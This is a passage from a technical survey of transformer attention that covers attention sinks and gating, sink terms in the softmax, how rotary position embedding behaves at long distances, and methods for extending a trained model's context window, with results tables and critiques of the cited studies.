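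Qiu and colleagues' less successful gates reveal more about what sinks are for. The first token kept 30.1% of the attention weight when all heads shared one set of gate values. It kept 29.7% when the gate acted on the values, and so depended on the token being attended to, not the token attending to it. It kept 36.4% when the gate was a learned constant. When they replaced σ(x) with 0.5 + 0.5σ(x), which can't fall below one half, the first token kept 45.1%, almost as much as with no gate. A gate replaces the sink only if it can get close to zero separately for each head and query. The gate that worked best was close to zero most of the time, with an average value of 0.116.

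Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in their 7B models.

| Gate | Sink ratio | Peak activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| Current vector, one gate per channel | 4.5% | 202 | 10.0 |
| Current vector, one gate per head | 6.4% | 186 | 10.1 |
| Current vector, one gate for all heads | 31.2% | 316 | 10.2 |
| Learned constant per channel | 42.2% | 1,922 | 10.1 |
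| Position only | 41.1% | 1,755 | 10.1 |
| Token's initial vector only | 31.1% | 1,966 | 10.0 |

This is strong evidence that sinks act as gates. It also means the softmax account is incomplete, because every head's weights still sum to one in the gated models, but few heads have sinks. The constraint matters only when a head has no other way to keep its output small. The over-mixing account is still consistent with these results, since a closed gate stops mixing just as a sink does. Repeating the Gemma experiment in a gated model would test this directly by showing whether the effect of changing a word spreads any further than it does in a model with sinks.

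Some of the improvement in gated models' predictions comes from something other than losing sinks. In the 15-billion-parameter model, the per-channel gate lowered perplexity from 6.03 to 5.76. The gate that couldn't close left the sink in place but still lowered perplexity to 5.90, nearly half of that gain. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of the benefit to non-linearity. Without a gate, the value matrix and W_O amount to a single linear map. The gate adds a non-linear step between them, which lets the head compute a wider range of functions.

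### Sink terms in the softmax

A designer can also change the softmax itself. Evan Miller proposed adding one to its denominator in 2023:

weight of token i = e^(x_i) / (1 + Σ e^(x_j))

where x_i is the attention score of token i. The weights can now sum to less than one. The extra term has the same effect as a token whose key and value are both zero, because a zero key always scores zero and e to the power of zero is one.

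Xiao and colleagues compared this with a learned sink token, which they added to the start of every training text. They trained three models with 160 million parameters each and measured perplexity with a cache of 1,024 tokens.

| Model | No first tokens kept | One kept | Two kept | Four kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary softmax | 27.87 | 18.49 | 18.05 | 18.05 |
| One added to the denominator | 29,214 | 19.90 | 18.27 | 18.01 |
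| Learned sink token | 1,235 | 18.01 | 18.01 | 18.02 |

Although the altered denominator meant that attention weights no longer had to sum to one, the model trained with it still used real tokens as sinks and performed very badly without them. The learned token worked better because keeping only that token as a sink was enough. Adding it did not hurt performance on seven standard benchmarks. When Xiao and colleagues trained a model with two such tokens, it needed both.

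OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models, released in August 2025, have a learned term in the denominator. Each head has its own trained number b, and the formula becomes

weight of token i = e^(x_i) / (e^b + Σ e^(x_j))

In the gate notation used earlier, the head's output is multiplied by σ(ln Z − b). For a head with b = 5 and a text of 1,000 irrelevant tokens that each score −3, this factor is 0.25, so the head's output is small. If one more token scores 8, the factor rises to 0.95, and nearly all the weight goes to that token. Miller's version is the case b = 0, where the factor is small only if the token scores are very low. This may be why the small model kept using its first tokens.

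The learned term is less flexible than a sink token or a gate, because b is the same for every query. It also doesn't change the relative weights of the real tokens, so it doesn't prevent attention dilution. With 100,000 irrelevant tokens instead of 1,000, the factor in the example would be 0.97 even if no token were relevant.

### Training only on late positions

Sun and colleagues tested whether sinks serve short-range prediction by changing which positions counted towards the training loss, the prediction error that training reduces. The models still read each text from the beginning.

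| Positions in the loss | Sink ratio | Peak activation | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 256 | 42.1% | 5,411 | 12.4 |
| 1 to 1,024 | 46.3% | 4,442 | 10.6 |
| 1 to 4,096 | 46.0% | 3,818 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 4,096 | 13.0% | 38,470 | 10.1 |
| 1,024 to 5,120 | 8.0% | 42,365 | 10.1 |
| 2,048 to 4,096 | 1.2% | 7,193 | 10.6 |
| 2,048 to 6,144 | 5.8% | 30,634 | 10.0 |

Leaving early positions out of the training loss nearly eliminated the measured sinks. Less training signal can't be the main reason, because the model whose loss covered positions 2,048 to 6,144 was trained on about as many positions as the baseline and predicted text slightly better. Sun and colleagues conclude that most sinks exist to help with local prediction.

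That conclusion is less secure than it looks, because Sun and colleagues compute the sink ratio on texts of 64 tokens. For the last four models in the table, none of those 64 positions ever counted towards the loss, so the low ratios describe heads at positions where the model was never trained to predict anything. The same heads could have strong sinks at position 3,000. The peak activations are a reason to suspect this, because they help to create sinks in ordinary models and here they grew up to eleven times larger than in the baseline, which is odd if the models had little need for a sink. Measuring the ratio at the trained positions would settle the matter.

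The over-mixing account predicts stronger sinks after training on longer texts. In the first three rows, the ratio rose by four points as training length increased from 256 to 1,024 tokens, then stayed level up to 4,096. This is weak support at best, although a 64-token test could miss a difference that appears only in longer texts.

In *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026) also changed which positions counted in the loss. They built a set of measurements called SinkProbe and applied it to models with about one million parameters, trained on 96-token strings of symbols. Each string contained several key-value pairs and ended with a question about one of them. When the loss counted every symbol as well as the answer, the first position received 31.6% of the attention on average. When it counted only the answer,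 the first position received 4.9%, and accuracy was about the same (33.3% against 32.0%).

They conclude that the training objective produces the sink. But they averaged over all positions, nearly all of which were untrained in the answer-only models, as in the experiment by Sun and colleagues. The accuracy comparison doesn't add much either, because picking a value from the string at random would score 25%. A calibration run fits the softmax account more directly. The first position received 9.5% of the attention when 15% of the filler symbols were randomised, and 43.8% when half were. Less predictable filler means fewer useful tokens to read, so more weight is left over. However, each setting had only one training run, and repeated runs of the baseline ranged from 8.9% to 45.5%.

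### Long texts without sinks

If heads put half their weight on a token with no content, removing sinks might help models use long contexts. Qiu and colleagues tested this by training a gated and an ordinary model on 3.5 trillion tokens and then on texts of 32,000 tokens. They then extended both models to 128,000 tokens without further training, using YaRN, which rescales the rotary position encoding. The table gives scores on RULER, a benchmark of synthetic tasks such as finding several inserted pieces of information in a long text.

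| Text length | Ordinary | Gated | Ordinary, extended | Gated, extended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 88.9 | 90.6 | 82.9 | 88.1 |
| 8,000 | 85.9 | 87.1 | 71.5 | 80.0 |
| 16,000 | 83.2 | 84.6 | 61.2 | 76.7 |
| 32,000 | 79.5 | 79.8 | 37.9 | 72.9 |
| 64,000 | – | – | 37.5 | 66.6 |
| 128,000 | – | – | 31.7 | 58.8 |

Within the training length, the gated model was barely better, and at 32,000 tokens the gap was only 0.3 points. Sinks therefore don't seem to take weight from useful tokens. A head can still give a relevant token a high score.

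The gap appeared after the extension. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the ordinary model relies on sinks to control how much its heads write, and that the sinks can't adjust when the position encoding changes without retraining. A gate doesn't use the position encoding, so it keeps working. This is plausible, but they acknowledge they have no rigorous explanation, and they compare only two models. The gate also makes heads non-linear, which could help by itself. A third model, whose gate can't close and so leaves the sinks in place, would separate the two effects.

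Rizwan and colleagues tested whether gating also makes a model read its context more evenly, but their models were too small to tell. Adding a gate lowered the average weight on the first position from 31.6% to 26.1%, well within the variation between training runs. The gate's average value was 0.686, compared with 0.116 in Qiu and colleagues' model, so after 1,500 training steps it had not learned to close. The longest test used only 768 tokens. They describe the gated model as favouring the end of the context more strongly than the ungated one, but their table shows that its accuracy was nearly equal in the first and last quarters (35.7% and 35.9%).

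They propose to run the same measurements on Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters and a context window of one million tokens. It has gates in its 24 full-attention layers. Its other 69 layers use linear attention, which has no softmax weights and so no sinks of this kind. They have published their criteria in advance and will count the sinks as gone if the first token receives less than 5% of the attention at every length up to a million tokens.

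## Rotary position embedding and its limits at long distance

Which tokens an attention head should read often depends on their positions, but the basic attention formula does not include position. Shuffling the key-value pairs of the earlier tokens would leave the head's output unchanged. Most current models add position information with rotary position embedding (RoPE), which Jianlin Su and colleagues introduced in 2021. RoPE rotates each query and key by angles proportional to the token's position, and adds no parameters to the model.

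### One pair of coordinates

RoPE splits a query or key into pairs of coordinates, and each pair can be drawn as an arrow in a plane. Suppose that for one pair the query's arrow has length r and direction α, and the key's arrow has length s and direction β. The model turns the query at position p by the angle pω and the key at position j by jω, where ω is the pair's rotary frequency. The dot product of two arrows is the product of their lengths times the cosine of the angle between them, so this pair contributes

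r s cos((α + pω) − (β + jω)) = r s cos(α − β + (p − j)ω)

to the match between query and key. The two positions appear only as the difference p − j. If both arrows have length one and start in the same direction, and ω is one radian (about 57 degrees), a key one token back contributes cos 1, or 0.54. That is true at positions 5 and 4 and equally true at positions 90,005 and 90,004. RoPE leaves the values alone, so position affects where a head reads but not what it copies.

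A head can still work out absolute position, because a token's distance from the first token is its position. In *Disentangling the Expressivity of RoPE*, Jerad, Svete and colleagues (2026) build a theoretical transformer that does this, using the start token as a fixed reference. They suggest that attention sinks in real models partly serve the same purpose. The experiments by Kiya and colleagues count against this, since the first key's rotation had little effect on the sink in most of the models they tested.

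With RoPE, the effect of position on attention scores depends only on the distance between tokens, but this holds exactly only when the arithmetic has no rounding error. BFloat16, a 16-bit number format common in training, can't represent every whole number above 256. *When Precision Meets Position* (Wang et al., 2025) found that RoPE breaks down in long-context training at this precision.

### Many frequencies at once

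A single pair is ambiguous, because an arrow that turns one radian per token points almost the same way again after six tokens. RoPE therefore gives every pair its own frequency. With h pairs and a RoPE base B, pair n turns by

ω_n = B^(−n/h) radians per token, for n = 0, 1, …, h − 1

and the attention score at distance m is the sum

S(m) = c₀ cos(mω₀ + φ₀) + c₁ cos(mω₁ + φ₁) + …

Here c_n is the product of the two arrows' lengths in pair n, divided by √d as before, and φ_n is the angle between them before rotation. The tokens' content determines c_n and φ_n, while the distance between the tokens determines only how much the rotation changes that angle.

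The pairs turn at very different speeds. *RoPE at the End of Its Rope?* (Wu, Du and Peng, 2026) gives the example of a head with 128 dimensions (64 pairs) and a base of 500,000, as in Llama 3. Over 32,768 tokens, the fastest pair makes about 5,215 full turns and the slowest makes about a hundredth of one. The same formula gives the other rows of this table and the figures for a million tokens.

| Pair | Radians per token | Tokens per turn | Turns in 32,768 tokens | Turns in a million tokens |
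|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fastest) | 1 | 6.3 | 5,215 | 159,155 |
| 16 | 0.038 | 167 | 196 | 5,985 |
| 32 | 0.0014 | 4,443 | 7.4 | 225 |
| 48 | 0.000053 | 118,000 | 0.28 | 8.5 |
| 63 (slowest) | 0.0000025 | 2.56 million | 0.013 | 0.39 |

Over 32,768 tokens, 42 of the 64 pairs complete at least one turn. Over a million tokens, 59 do.

### What heads do with fast and slow pairs

Fast pairs let a head pick out an exact distance. To attend to the previous token, a head can learn query and key matrices that set φ_n to −ω_n, so that each pair contributes c_n cos((m − 1)ω_n), which is largest at m = 1. When the key moves from distance 1 to distance 2, the cosine falls from 1 to 0.54 in the fastest pair, but by only one part in a million in pair 32. The fastest pair alone is not enough, because its cosine returns to 0.96 at distance 7 and 0.9998 at distance 45, so a reliable previous-token head needs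 several fast pairs whose peaks coincide only at distance 1.

Slow pairs are better for matching content at any distance. At 32,768 tokens, a match in the slowest pair still contributes 99.7% of what it would at distance zero.

In *Round and Round We Go! What Makes Rotary Positional Encodings Useful?* (2025), Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues found both uses in Gemma 7B. The model's positional heads, such as those that attend to the previous token, rely on the fastest pairs. Overall, however, the queries and keys are largest in the slow pairs, which Barbero and colleagues suspect carry meaning. They also point out that the slow pairs still rotate slightly. With a base of 500,000, the slowest pair reaches a quarter turn at about 640,000 tokens. Beyond that distance, a match in that pair lowers the key's attention score instead of raising it. Barbero and colleagues propose p-RoPE, which leaves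 a share of the slowest pairs unrotated.

Other models also have heads that attend to tokens at a fixed distance. *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention* shows heads in Qwen2.5-7B that attend to the current token, one or two tokens back, or more than 500 tokens back. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (2025) found that in small models trained on synthetic tasks, a single head did nearly all the positional processing in the early layers.

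The roles of fast and slow pairs aren't always this distinct. *Probing Rotary Position Embeddings Through Frequency Entropy* (2026) describes earlier findings about them as conflicting. Differences in training text may be one reason. According to *How Data Shapes RoPE Frequency Usage* (2026), models come to use the frequencies that match the distances between related tokens in their data. Some pairs may also go largely unused. In *The Rotary Position Embedding May Cause Dimension Inefficiency in Attention Heads*, Chiang and Yogatama showed in a controlled experiment that RoPE can cause this. They suspect the reason is the wide range of angles through which it rotates those dimensions.

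### RoPE does not simply make attention decay

With RoPE, the upper limit on the attention score for a given query and key tends to fall as the distance between them grows, because the rotated coordinate pairs point in increasingly different directions and partly cancel. *Base of RoPE Bounds Context Length* (Men, Xu and colleagues, 2024) restates this result, which is the source of the claim in many descriptions of RoPE that it makes attention fade with distance. That claim goes further than the result, which doesn't determine where the actual scores lie below the limit.

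The sum above shows that rotary encoding does not force a head's scores to decay with distance. Replacing the 1 in the previous-token head with 500 moves the highest score to 500 tokens back and leaves the maximum unchanged. Barbero, Vitvitskyi and colleagues also show that if queries and keys are independent random vectors with a mean of zero, the expected score is zero at every distance, so it does not decay.

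Decay does occur in one important case. When the query and key point the same way in every pair and all the pairs have equal weight, the score is proportional to

cos(mω₀) + cos(mω₁) + … + cos(mω₆₃)

This sum is 64 at distance zero. With a base of 500,000, it averages about 10 at distances near 32,768, because the positive and negative contributions of most pairs cancel over that range. Whether a trained head shows the same decline depends on which pairs it uses.

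Measurements of trained models don't show attention decaying steadily with distance either. *HoPE* (Chen, Lv and colleagues) compared several position encodings and found that attention decays with distance only over short ranges. Over the whole context it is U-shaped, high at the start and the end. The paper attributes this shape in RoPE models to components that the model learns.

RoPE seems to make nearby tokens easier to use. Jerad and colleagues trained small transformers to classify strings, using RoPE with seven bases or no position encoding, and measured the longest strings they classified perfectly. On a task that depends on the symbol just before the current position, RoPE did better than no encoding at six of the seven bases. On a task that only requires knowing whether a symbol occurred earlier, at any distance, it did worse at all seven. *Deconstructing Positional Information*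 also found that RoPE helped on a task about relative positions and hurt on one that depended only on counting tokens. A head that must ignore distance has to learn to avoid the pairs of dimensions that RoPE makes sensitive to it.

### How large the base has to be

If content matching relies on pairs of dimensions that rotate slowly, longer contexts need pairs that rotate even more slowly, and therefore a larger base. Men and colleagues tried to calculate how large the base must be, using an argument with four premises.

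1. The coordinates of queries and keys are independent and have the same spread, σ.
2. A relevant key is the query plus some random noise with a mean of zero.
3. A context length is usable if, at every distance up to that length, a relevant key scores at least as high on average as a random one.
4. A single attention operation has to do the work.

The first two imply that the relevant key's average advantage is 2σ² times the sum of cosines above. The usable length therefore ends where that sum first drops below zero. Men and colleagues numerically computed the smallest base that keeps the sum from dropping below zero at each length.

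In *Rotary Positional Embeddings as Phase Modulation*, Liu (2026) derives a different minimum base by requiring that the slowest pair not complete a full turn within the context. Otherwise, even that pair could have the same rotation angle at two distant positions. For a context of L tokens, the base must therefore exceed L/2π.

| Context length | Minimum base, Men and colleagues | Minimum base, Liu |
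|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4,300 | 160 |
| 4,000 | 27,000 | 640 |
| 32,000 | 640,000 | 5,100 |
| 128,000 | 7.8 million | 20,000 |
| 1 million | 510 million | 160,000 |

At a million tokens the two differ by a factor of about 3,200. The minimum base that Men and colleagues calculate also grows much faster than the context, probably because the sum must stay positive at every distance. If the fast pairs cancelled out perfectly, the sum would stay positive up to a distance of roughly 0.6 times the base, so a base of about 1.7 million would be enough for a million tokens. But the fast pairs add irregular fluctuations, and a longer context has more distances at which one of them can push the sum below zero. The third premise is very strict, because a head can still be useful if it occasionally ranks a relevant key too low at one distance.

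The experiments by Men and colleagues support the idea of a minimum base better than they support the exact values predicted for it. They trained a two-billion-parameter model from scratch with a base of only 100, on texts of 4,096 tokens. It could retrieve information only from about the last 500 tokens. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on 32,000-token texts with a range of bases. Perplexity hardly changed, but accuracy on Long-eval, which asks about one sentence among many similar ones, dropped sharply when the base was below the predicted minimum. The base with the best perplexity, 200,000, had very low accuracy. With a base of 500, the model kept a low perplexity up to 128,000 tokens but failed to retrieve facts from a context of 1,000.

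These results are a good reason not to judge long-context ability by perplexity. But some released models have a base below the calculated minimum. Llama 2 7B, for example, has a base of 10,000, while the minimum for its training length of 4,096 is about 27,000. Men and colleagues acknowledge that the limit isn't strict, since stacked layers can pass information further than any single layer can.

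Liu reaches the opposite conclusion about depth, arguing that deeper models need a larger base because small misalignments compound from layer to layer. This is hard to reconcile with how RoPE works, because each layer rotates fresh queries and keys, uses them to compute scores and then discards the rotation, so the angles themselves don't accumulate. Liu also derives a maximum base, which depends on the number format. Above it, the slow pairs turn so little per token that rounding erases the change.

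The first premise of Men and colleagues fails badly in at least one model. In 40,960 comparisons between two keys in the first layer of Qwen3-8B, Wu and colleagues measured how much each rotary pair of dimensions contributed to the difference in score. One slow pair, number 51, accounted for 92% of the total squared size of these contributions. It turns by only 0.54 radians over 32,768 tokens. A sum that gives all 64 pairs equal weight therefore describes such a head poorly. The head may still fail at longer distances, because if the pair's contribution is largest at distance zero, it changes sign at about 95,000 tokens.

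### When the order of two keys becomes a coin toss

Du, Harris and colleagues (2026), in *RoPE Distinguishes Neither Positions Nor Tokens in Long Contexts, Provably*, make a more pessimistic argument. They hold a query and its keys fixed and ask what happens to the scores as the context grows. If it is long enough, every pair turns many times. A cosine averages zero over many turns and its square averages one half, so the score at a randomly chosen distance behaves like a random draw with mean zero and variance

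(c₀² + c₁² + …) / 2

The difference between two keys' scores is a sum of the same form, so it is negative about half the time, whichever key scored higher at distance zero. The same reasoning applies to one key at two distances, so a head becomes no more likely to favour the nearer position than a much more distant one. In both cases the probability of the wrong order approaches 0.5. Du and colleagues also prove that a score can stay exactly the same when a key moves to another position or a different token replaces it.

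The argument depends on the score being roughly normally distributed, which requires that no pair dominates and that the pairs are nearly independent. Pair 51 in Qwen3-8B violates the first condition. Wu and colleagues, two of whom co-wrote the earlier paper, add that a sum of 64 cosines has a maximum, so its distribution cannot be exactly normal. They now present the limit of one half as conditional.

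For a base of 500,000, the limit does not depend on a normal distribution. Whole-number multiples of the 64 frequencies never add up to a whole number of turns unless every multiple is zero, so over an infinite context the angles pass through all combinations equally often. Adding half a turn to every angle reverses the sign of the difference, so positive and negative differences are equally common. But the slowest pair takes 2.56 million tokens to complete one turn, so a head that relies on the slowest pairs is still far from the limit at a million tokens.

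Raising the base postpones the problem, but it has a drawback. Du and colleagues show that a larger base helps a head tell tokens apart but makes it worse at telling positions apart, because fewer pairs turn quickly. Of 64 pairs, 16 turn by more than a tenth of a radian per token with a base of 10,000, 12 with a base of 500,000, and 8 with a base of 500 million. The loss is gradual because the fastest pair turns by one radian per token whatever the base.

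### Semantic reversal and positional insensitivity

Wu and colleagues replace the limit with two failures measurable at a given length. For a query and two keys, let D(m) be the difference between the keys' scores when both are at distance m from the query, with the keys ordered so that D(0) is positive. A semantic reversal occurs at any distance where D(m) is negative. In their illustration, "France" scores higher than "chair" for the query "country" at distance zero, but lower at some greater distance. The reversal probability is the share of distances from 0 to M − 1 at which D(m) is negative, where M is the context length.

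The second failure concerns one key and a shift of one token. Wu and colleagues define the response as

g(m) = |S(m + 1) − S(m)| / √(c₀² + c₁² + …)

A head is positionally insensitive at distance m if g(m) is below a chosen threshold. Dividing by the size of the coefficients prevents a head from looking sensitive merely because its scores are large.

Both failures depend on how much weight a head puts in the fast pairs. It needs enough to detect a one-token shift, but adding weight further disturbs the ranking of two keys. As the context grows, slower pairs also begin to turn many times and add to the disturbance. The remaining pairs turn too little per token to restore the lost sensitivity. Wu and colleagues derive a length beyond which the same score difference can't both keep its reversal probability under a set tolerance and respond by more than a set threshold to a one-token shift.

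The theorem improves on the earlier arguments because it doesn't require equal weights. It does assume fixed queries and keys, a head in which every coordinate rotates, frequencies that follow the standard formula, and a normal approximation whose error stays within a stated limit. A length beyond the bound rules out joint reliability, but a shorter length doesn't guarantee it.

The bound is very loose for real models. Wu and colleagues give a length sufficient for it to take effect, which is about 520 million tokens with Qwen3-8B's frequencies and an error tolerance of 0.1. Their proof uses a conservative constant, and the much smaller value they fitted to measurements would reduce the length to about 5 million. The bound could apply much earlier only if the head had to respond to a one-token shift almost as strongly as is mathematically possible. So the theorem shows that a trade-off exists,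 but it can't explain why a model fails at 32,000 tokens, or even at a million.

### From single scores to whole models

These results all concern the scores of single heads with fixed queries and keys. In a working model, every layer after the first computes its queries and keys from vectors that already contain information from the context. Heads can also specialise, with one using fast pairs to find a position and another using slow pairs to match content, so the model can do both even if a single head has to trade one off against the other. The causal mask also supplies position information, which models trained without any position encoding can learn to use.

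Du and colleagues considered this objection and report that, in their empirical analysis, multiple heads and layers were not enough to overcome the limits. They suggest that future models may need a new way of encoding position. Their finding is the most important claim in the dispute, because without it the theorems describe only parts of a model. Still, it is a weaker claim than saying that whole models fail half the time. Whole models clearly lose accuracy at long distances, but their behavior there is not random. The gated model by Qiu and colleagues, which uses RoPE, scored 58.8 on RULER at 128,000 tokens, and most such retrieval would be impossible if attention scores were random.

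Training can also reduce the problem without replacing RoPE. *Shuffle the Context* reports that after ordinary long-context training, accuracy depends strongly on where the evidence is in the text. Its method gives the model two versions of each text with different rotary positions and trains it to make the same predictions for both. This raised RULER scores by up to 12.04% at 64,000 tokens for Llama 3 8B and by 2.71% at 256,000 for Qwen3 4B. The rotary formula did not change, so some of the dependence on position must come from what the models learned.

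Another response is to leave some coordinates unrotated. In p-RoPE, a key's score is the sum of a constant that depends only on content and a part that rotates with distance. Wu and colleagues show that a large enough constant in favour of the right key can keep its score highest at every distance. But when the same key appears at two positions, the constant is the same for both, so it can't help a head tell them apart. Models can also combine layers that use RoPE with layers that don't, as in *Rope to Nope and Back Again* (Yang, Venkitesh and colleagues, 2025). Methods that rescale the frequencies of a trained model face the same trade-off.

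### What RoPE Profiler found

Wu and colleagues also tested whether the two failures they describe predict how a model can be improved. Their tool, RoPE Profiler, records queries and keys while a model runs on a benchmark, then calculates what the scores would be at other distances. It uses the results to give each task a semantic score (one minus the average reversal probability) and a positional score (the average response to a one-token shift). They applied it to Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on 49 task settings from nine benchmark sources, and ranked the settings by which weakness was relatively worse.

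Reasoning tasks tended to be more prone to semantic reversal, while tasks that involve finding one key among many tended to be more prone to positional insensitivity. The two models' rankings correlated at 0.658. They differed most on questions about which item comes just before or after a given one in a list. Qwen's three settings of this kind ranked among the most prone to semantic reversal, while Llama's ranked 34th to 38th.

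Wu and colleagues then changed the fast pairs in 5% of each model's heads, without retraining. In settings prone to semantic reversal, they weakened the fast pairs' contribution to the score or stopped the pairs rotating. In the other settings, they strengthened that contribution. Where none of three such changes helped, they tried four more on 10% of the heads. The best change raised accuracy in 31 of the 49 settings for Qwen, by up to 20 percentage points, and in 32 for Llama, by up to 25 points.

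Those two figures rest on very few questions. Qwen's 20-point gain came from counting objects in texts of about 16,000 tokens, where its correct answers rose from 1 to 6 out of 25. Llama's 25-point gain came from finding neighbouring items in a list, where its correct answers rose from 0 to 3 out of 12. Only one of the seven changes produced 3 correct answers, and the other six produced at most one each.

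Each reported gain is also the best of several candidates, measured on the same examples Wu and colleagues used to choose it. If three changes were each equally likely to raise or lower accuracy, independently of one another, the best of them would show a gain in 88% of settings by chance. Ties and similarities between the candidates reduce that figure, but gains in under two thirds of settings are no evidence that the diagnosis picked the right direction. Testing the opposite direction in each setting would have been a useful control. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that anyone deploying such a change must first test it on new examples.

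A few results are more convincing. On 150 questions about the topics of long conversations, all three ways of strengthening Qwen's fast pairs helped, and the best raised accuracy from 58% to 66%. The diagnosis implied that weaker fast pairs would help Qwen find neighbouring items in a list, but removing their contribution cut its score from 6 out of 12 to 3 in the shortest setting, as one would expect if fast pairs encode exact positions. In Llama, multiplying the fast pairs' contribution by 2.5 in only 52 heads reduced accuracy on a simple task about a person's location from 96% to zero, so the model evidently depends on the balance between fast and slow pairs in those heads.

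The longest texts in these tests had about 16,000 tokens. Over that distance, the slow pair that dominates Qwen3-8B's first layer turns by only 0.27 radians, so the experiments could not show whether slow pairs cause reversals at hundreds of thousands of tokens.

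## Extending a trained model to longer contexts

Attention over long texts takes a lot of computation, so developers usually train a language model on texts of 4,000 to 8,000 tokens and lengthen its context window only near the end of training. *Mid-Training of Large Language Models* (Mo, Shi and colleagues, 2025) surveys this stage in recent models. Models with RoPE fail on texts much longer than those they were trained on, so developers usually slow RoPE's rotation and then train the model further.

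### Why an unmodified model fails

*Extending Context Window of Large Language Models via Position Interpolation* (Chen, Wong and colleagues, 2023) measured the failure in LLaMA 7B, which was trained on contexts of 2,048 tokens. Its perplexity was 7.20 at that length and above 1,000 at 4,096. Such a model also loses access to nearby information, so it can't answer a question at position 3,000 even if the answer is at position 2,900. The model saw distances of 100 tokens in training, but the softmax also covers keys more than 2,048 tokens back, and high scores for a few of those can take weight away from the answer.

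The older explanation is that the slow pairs reach angles that did not occur in training. In a head with 128 dimensions and a base of 10,000, 50 of the 64 pairs complete at least one turn within the training length of 8,192 tokens, so they pass through every angle. The other 14 do not complete a turn, and the slowest covers only 15% of a circle in training but would make 2.4 turns over 131,072 tokens.

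Chen and colleagues illustrated the danger by fitting the attention score's sum of cosines to random values between about −1 and 1 at distances below 2,048. At longer distances, the fitted curve exceeded 8,000. This shows that scores could become huge beyond the training length, but not that they do in a trained model. A sum of cosines can never exceed the sum of its coefficients, so values this large require huge coefficients that happen to cancel at the trained distances. When Chen and colleagues penalised large coefficients, the curve could stay about as small outside the trained range as inside it.

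*Frayed RoPE and Long Inputs* (Wertheimer, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a more specific account of the damage, based mainly on Llama 3 8B with checks in Gemma 7B and OLMo 7B. Before rotation, a head's keys all point in similar directions, and so do its queries. The two clusters lie roughly opposite each other, so the average dot product of a query and a key is negative. The sink's key is very short, so its dot product with any query is close to zero, which is higher than the typically negative scores of ordinary keys. Gu and colleagues attributed the sink's high scores to its key's angle instead, but in both accounts the sink receives the most attention only while ordinary keys score lower.

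RoPE rotates each key by a different angle, which spreads the clusters out. They stay apart within the training length but overlap beyond it, and some irrelevant keys end up pointing the same way as the query. Suppose a sink scores 0 and 8,191 other tokens score −10 each. The sink then gets 73% of the weight. If rotation raises ten of those tokens to a score of 2, the sink's share drops to about 1%, and the head's output comes almost entirely from the values of those ten irrelevant tokens.

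The measurements in Llama 3 8B fit this account. The sink's weight was stable up to the training length of 8,192 tokens, then fell sharply towards zero. When Wertheimer and colleagues left out the rotation, the sink's weight stayed roughly constant. The highest product between a query and any key rose with length only when they applied the rotation.

The two explanations are compatible, since unseen angles could make the clusters overlap. The evidence that losing sinks causes the failure is still mostly that the two happen together. Restoring the sink's weight by hand in an unmodified model would test this directly. Qiu and colleagues' gated models provide some indirect support, because they relied little on sinks and lost much less accuracy after extension.

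Wertheimer and colleagues also trained models with different kinds of rotation on texts of 4,000 tokens. The table gives RULER scores for models with three billion parameters.

| Rotation | 4,000 tokens | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary RoPE | 46.2 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| Half of each head's channels | 51.3 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| All channels, fast frequencies only | 28.0 | 14.3 | 5.1 |
| Half the channels, fast frequencies only (RoPE-ID) | 44.9 | 37.5 | 22.0 |
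| RoPE-ID with score scaling | 44.9 | 43.4 | 42.0 |
| Ordinary RoPE, extended with YaRN | 43.9 | 45.1 | 40.1 |

One model used only fast frequencies, so every pair of channels completed a full turn during training and no angle was new at 16,000 tokens. It still lost four fifths of its score, so avoiding new angles is not enough. RoPE-ID, which also leaves half the channels unrotated to keep the clusters apart, lost about half. Score scaling, which sharpens attention as texts grow, recovered nearly all of RoPE-ID's loss. Much of the remaining problem was therefore attention spreading over more tokens.

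### Five ways to slow the rotation

Let s be the new context length divided by the training length. Extending a model from 8,192 to 131,072 tokens gives s = 16. The simplest method, position interpolation, replaces position p with p/s, which in this example divides every angle by 16. Two tokens 131,072 positions apart then have the same relative rotation as two tokens 8,192 apart had before, so every angle stays within the range used in training. Chen and colleagues calculated that interpolated scores are about 600 times more stable than extrapolated ones by comparing two theoretical upper limits, one on how far a score strays between neighbouring trained positions and the other on the total size of a score.

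Position interpolation makes it harder to tell neighbouring tokens apart. The fastest pair now turns by 1/16 of a radian per token, so moving a matching key by one position lowers that pair's cosine from 1 to 0.998 instead of 0.54. *YaRN* (Peng, Quesnelle and colleagues, 2023) extended LLaMA 7B's context 16-fold, from 2,048 to 32,768 tokens, and trained the model for another 400 steps. With position interpolation, the model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge with four options per question, fell from 35.7 to 25.9, barely above chance.

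NTK-aware scaling avoids this by slowing the fast pairs less. The name refers to the neural tangent kernel, a theory of how networks learn, according to which they need high-frequency inputs to represent fine detail. It replaces the base B with

B′ = B × s^(d/(d − 2))

where d is the number of dimensions in a head. For d = 128, B = 10,000 and s = 16, the new base is about 167,000. The fastest pair is unchanged and the slowest turns exactly 16 times more slowly. Pair n slows by a factor of 16^(n/63).

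NTK-aware scaling still takes some slow pairs beyond their trained range. Pair 56 covers at most 0.41 of a circle in 8,192 tokens. The new base slows it by a factor of 11.8, but the text is 16 times longer, so it reaches 0.56 of a circle. Peng and colleagues say this is why NTK-aware scaling works much better than position interpolation without further training, but worse after further training. In practice, developers have to set s higher than the extension they want.

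Direct base increase means choosing a larger base without using the formula, usually followed by a lot of further training. *Effective Long-Context Scaling of Foundation Models* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) used this method for Llama 2, and Meta raised Code Llama's base to a million. In the factor-16 example, a base of 500,000 is large enough to keep every pair within the range of angles covered in training. But it slows the slowest pair by a factor of 47, nearly three times as much as the extension requires, and it slows pair 32 by a factor of 7.1, compared with 4.1 under the formula. The model therefore needs training to recover the lost precision.

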